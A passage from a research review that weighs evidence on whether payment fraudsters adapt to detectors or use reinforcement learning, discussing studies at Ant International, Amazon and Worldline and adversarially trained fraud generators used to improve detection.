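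Zeng and colleagues ran each experiment from only three random starting points, so the smaller differences between scores could be due to chance. *FraudBench* also raises doubts about FRAUD-RLA's results on the Kaggle payments, where the learner set some features freely and left others fixed. Each disguised feature combines several original ones, so a fraudster who changed the amount or merchant might alter many of them at once. Some of the payments that passed may therefore not correspond to any possible purchase. Zeng and colleagues could not check validity on these data either, because the disguise hides the rules that real payments obey. The same doubt applies to the mimic's successes, though perhaps less strongly when it reproduced the correlations in genuine payments.

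### Fraudsters in company records

Company records show what fraudsters do, but not how they decide to do it. In November 2026, He and colleagues studied these decisions at Ant International using inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

Their data covered 1.29 million users and 26.28 million payments. They described each situation by the user's earlier payments and their outcomes, and each action by the next payment's card, device, amount, timing and other details. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation and action. To find the weights, they compared real fraud sequences with sequences that their own policy generated from the same starting point. In simplified form, each weight w changes by

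Δw = η(μ_real − μ_generated − λw),

where μ is the average value of the feature in each set of sequences, η is the step size and λ keeps the weights from growing too large. If a feature appears in 30% of real steps but only 10% of generated ones, its weight tends to rise. The policy then trains on the new reward, generates new sequences, and the comparison starts again. A model adapted from Ant's risk system supplies the outcomes of the generated payments.

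Some features in the reward combine an action with the previous outcome, such as changing cards after a rejection. Adding the generated frauds to the training data of Ant's main detector raised its AUC by 0.39 percentage points. When He and colleagues left these combinations out of the reward, the generated frauds lowered the AUC by 0.26 points. This suggests that real fraudsters react to rejection in patterns that a detector can use.

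One such pattern was a run of quick retries after failed payments. It appeared in 3.95% of sequences that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment. That makes it about 16 times as common in fraud sequences, but it still misses 96% of them. Honest customers also retry failed payments, so if one sequence in a thousand ended in fraud, fewer than 2% of the sequences the pattern matched would be fraudulent.

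He and colleagues then tested two detectors on part of Ant's live traffic for 30 days. Training with the generated frauds raised the share of fraud found among the riskiest 2% of payments from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, or about $25 per payment.

Some of this gain may not come from reconstructing fraudsters' behaviour. In an offline test on the main detector, the generated frauds raised the same measure by 1.62 points, but repeating real frauds in the training data raised it by 1.09. The live test did not include a comparison with repeated real frauds.

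Butler and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence from Amazon. They report that fraudsters "poke" at the system looking for holes, and that frauds can then collect just below the line at which it sends orders for investigation. FraudFox, which Amazon has put into production, combines the scores of several risk models and updates their weights as new results arrive. It gives a labelled order more influence the closer it lies to the line, with a weight of

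γ = βe^(−αD),

where D is the order's distance from the line and α and β are adjustable constants.

Frauds might collect just below the line for investigation even if nobody adapted. Suppose 10 frauds have risk scores between 30 and 40, 20 between 40 and 50, and 40 between 50 and 60, and the company investigates everything above 60. More than half of the frauds that pass are in the band nearest the line because frauds tend to have high scores. A shift in the frauds' scores after the line moved would be stronger evidence of adaptation. Butler and colleagues show no such data, and their picture of frauds near the line is an illustration. They chart the reduction in Amazon's losses without giving amounts. In their other test of adaptation, which is synthetic, a good risk model and a nearly useless one suddenly swap roles.

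Unlike the Banksealer attacker, most fraudsters with a newly stolen card do not seem to imitate the cardholder. Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues studied successive frauds on the same card in *An Adversary Model of Fraudsters' Behavior to Improve Oversampling in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2023), using real payments from the processor Worldline. *FRAUD-RLA* cites this study for the finding that the cardholder's habits did not seem to influence most fraudsters' first payment.

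Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues built one model that predicts a fraud from the previous ones on the same card and another that generates whole sequences of frauds. Later frauds on a card were more predictable than earlier ones, and detectors trained with the models' artificial frauds performed competitively with those trained by standard methods. These results are evidence of regularity over time, which could come from adaptation or habit.

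Amazon has also trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. In *ProFraudGuard*, Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan (2026) trained a language model to generate fraudulent business registrations and a detector to recognise them. The generator earned a higher reward when the detector gave its registration a lower risk score. Other parts of the reward encouraged novelty and correct formatting, and discouraged copying legitimate businesses.

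In the early rounds, the detector's precision–recall score fell by almost 11% as the generator learned to get past it. After further training, the score reached 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the original detector. A detector trained on registrations from a language model that had received no such feedback scored 0.38. So the feedback probably made the artificial frauds more useful, although Singh and colleagues say the model without feedback also made formatting errors.

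The paper's main result is that its detectors found 21.51% more fraud than earlier systems. The original detector, which had no adversarial training, accounted for 18.46 points of this in a week of registrations, and the adversarially trained one added 3.05 points. The estimated 17.6% improvement in annual savings comes from an offline analysis.

Unlike a card fraudster, this generator received risk scores instead of yes-or-no answers and could practise offline without losing any cards. Its success against the early detector shows that reinforcement learning can find weaknesses in a company's model under those conditions, but it is not evidence that a criminal has done so from outside the company.

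### Evidence of adaptation, evidence of reinforcement learning

The evidence that fraudsters adapt is fairly good. Tan and colleagues described the clearest case, an attack wave in January 2023 in which fraudsters found flaws in a payment company's detector and its loss rate doubled. The reactions to rejected payments at Ant International also suggest adaptation. Amazon's account of fraudsters probing its system is weaker evidence.

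An attacker can react to a classifier's answers without learning from them. For example, a fraudster might always try another card when a payment fails. Each action then depends on the last answer, but the rule works no better on the thousandth card than on the first, whereas a learner would change the rule. To tell the two apart, a company could link many cards to one attacker and check whether the first payment on each new card became more likely to pass. Even a clear improvement would not show that the attacker used reinforcement learning, because people who tried things by hand and shared what worked would improve too.

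An inverse reinforcement learning model of fraud does not show that fraudsters use reinforcement learning. The method assumes that recorded behaviour is close to optimal for some unknown reward, then finds a reward that fits. He et al. could have applied it to people following a fixed script. The policy in their model learns by reinforcement because the researchers designed it to.

None of these studies documents a criminal using reinforcement learning against a payment system. Singh and colleagues write that attackers increasingly use generative AI to create convincing identities, but they describe no case, and an attacker could use such a tool without training anything on a detector's outputs. The studies were not designed to find criminals' software, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody uses it. A company's records contain payments and their outcomes, which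 may look much the same whether a person or a program chose the payments. Seized software or a report from an insider would be stronger evidence.
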